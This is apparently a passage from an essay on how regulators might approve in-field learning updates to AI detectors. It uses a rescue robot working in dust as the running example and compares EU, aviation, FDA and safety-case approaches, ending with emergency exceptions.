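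Medical devices have an advantage over the rescue robot because doctors often learn the correct diagnosis later and can supply labels. Even so, a planned update to one system can cause problems in others. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds. An update to the first system follows its approved plan and improves accuracy for elderly patients, but it slightly changes what the scores mean, and the other two systems were designed for the old meaning.

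The same could happen between the robot's detector and its hazard map. If an update made the detector more confident but no more reliable, as Tent can, the map would add evidence from its detections faster than before. An approval plan for the detector would need to include tests of the map and the route planner.

Standards for automated vehicles use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should address and calls for independent assessment, but doesn't set pass/fail criteria for the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers following either standard keep monitoring performance after release and reconsider the safety case when the system changes. Neither standard is binding unless a law or contract makes it so.

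A safety case for the rescue robot might claim that the updated detector misses no more people than the source model. An assessor could object that the held-out set has only clean images, so it doesn't test the detector in dust. The engineers would then have to find evidence from dusty conditions or drop the claim. It is better to raise this objection during the assessment than after an accident, which is when NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its test data.

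| Approach | Testing | Records | Human approval | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy and robustness before sale, including planned changes | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Provider or outside body assesses the system, and people oversee its use | Allowed within limits set in advance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment that includes foreseeable learning | Software versions for five years, safety decisions for one | Outside body assesses learning safety systems | Allowed if changes can't create hazards |
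| EASA guidance | Separate test data covering the defined operating conditions | Data, model versions and performance in service | Regulator approves a frozen model | Outside the guidance |
| US medical-device plans | Each change must pass tests fixed in the plan | Results of each change | FDA authorises the plan, and the manufacturer releases the changes | Possible for specific planned changes |
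| Safety-case standards | Whatever evidence the claims need | The argument, its evidence and performance in use | Independent assessor reviews the argument | Possible if the argument still holds |

Machinery law could make it awkward for a person to approve a new model during the mission. Where an autonomous machine needs a remote supervisor, the supervisory function may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state. Read literally, this excludes approving a new model, so the operator would need a separate control to do so. The machine also can't operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so a robot that lost its radio link under rubble might have to stop.

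### Updates that a regulator could approve in advance

The easiest update to approve is a switch between sets of weights that engineers trained before the mission, as in the method that Antonazzi and colleagues build on. Every version already exists, so assessors can test them all. Training new weights in the building is harder to approve, but a plan for the rescue robot could limit the danger with conditions like these:

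1. Only the search detector may change. The system that prevents collisions stays frozen.
2. The program may change only the normalisation statistics and a small set of weights, each within a fixed range.
3. The source model keeps running, and the updated copy may add detections but not remove any.
4. The robot returns to the source model if the copy's recall on the stored images drops by more than two percentage points, if its false alarms exceed a set rate, or if the lens becomes clean.
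5. The robot saves every version that influences its route or its map.

Assessors would then test the update procedure instead of a single model. If they ran it in 299 independent trial missions and it never broke the agreed limits, they could be 95% confident that it would break them in fewer than 1% of similar missions. The trials would need different buildings, people and kinds of dust. Simulation would make that many trials practical, but Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison found that synthetic fog was a poor substitute for real fog, so at least some trials should use real dust.

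| Update | Approval in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between tested sets of weights | Yes | Assessors can test every version |
| Recomputing statistics within fixed limits | Probably | The change is small and easy to reverse |
| Training a few weights, with the source model still running | Possibly | Assessors can test the procedure, but real dust may differ from the trials |
| Retraining the whole model on an operator's labels | Probably not | The result depends on a few images from one building |
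| Teaching the detector to find a new kind of object | No | The intended purpose changes |
| Changing the collision detector or the rollback rules | No | The other safeguards depend on them |

Automatic rollback doesn't justify approval by itself, because the label-free monitors that trigger it can miss errors the model makes with high confidence. The third condition in the plan gives better protection because it works even when the monitors detect nothing.

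### Whether to permit learning in the field

A ban on field learning leaves the robot with a model that its operators know is failing. Assessors tested this frozen model on clear images, so their results don't show how it performs in heavy dust. There is no evidence for the updated model in those conditions either, so the ban may not be the more cautious choice.

Suppose the frozen detector finds 10 of every 100 people in dust. An update raises this to 30 in four missions out of five, but in the fifth the updated model collapses and finds nobody. The average is 24, more than twice what the frozen model finds. Updating would be better on average unless the model collapsed in at least two thirds of missions. If the updated model could only add detections to the frozen model's, the average would be at least 26, and no mission would fall below the frozen model's 10. The operator would still have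 to deal with any extra false alarms.

The objection is that nobody knows the real figures. An operator who knows that a frozen detector fails in dust can distrust it when it detects nothing, and send a dog or a firefighter instead. An updated detector may fail differently in every building, and the operator may trust it because its confidence scores are rising. Investigators also learn less from accidents when every robot runs a different model. A ban on field updates could even save lives if it led manufacturers to fit lens wipers and better thermal cameras.

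A complete ban on field updates would prevent engineers from collecting the evidence that might justify lifting it. Regulators could avoid this by allowing robots to train updated copies in shadow mode, without acting on them. After each mission, engineers could compare the outputs of the approved and updated models with what rescuers found. This would help future missions, but not people awaiting rescue in the current one.

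### Exceptions for emergencies

Article 46 of the AI Act allows an exception for emergencies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists it among the cases where a provider needs no prior conformity assessment. Authorities can temporarily allow a high-risk system into use while its assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities can use the system without permission and request it during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard its results.

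This may not help the rescue robot, though it seems well suited to a collapsed building. Since the Omnibus, Article 46 no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, and the Commission doesn't have to copy it into machinery law. The Machinery Regulation has its own emergency procedure, but one collapsed building would not trigger it, because the EU must first have activated an emergency mode for its internal market and designated the machines as crisis-relevant goods. A member state can then waive the outside assessment, though the manufacturer must still show that the machine meets every safety requirement.

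The argument for a broader exception is that a trapped person may die within hours, while an assessment can take months. Incident commanders already decide whether to send firefighters into unsafe buildings, so it seems odd to forbid them from trying an updated detector when the old one has stopped working.

But nearly every mission of a rescue robot is an emergency, so an exception for emergencies would cover most of its working life and give manufacturers little reason to seek approval. The people at risk also can't object, and if the updated model misses them, people may never find out why. Discarding the results afterwards wouldn't help a survivor whom rescuers had already passed by.

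A narrower exception could let the commander use an untested update to find additional people, but not to declare a room empty. Rooms where the updated model found no one would stay on the search list. Anyone the model missed would then be no worse off than without the update, unless false alarms drew rescuers away from that person.
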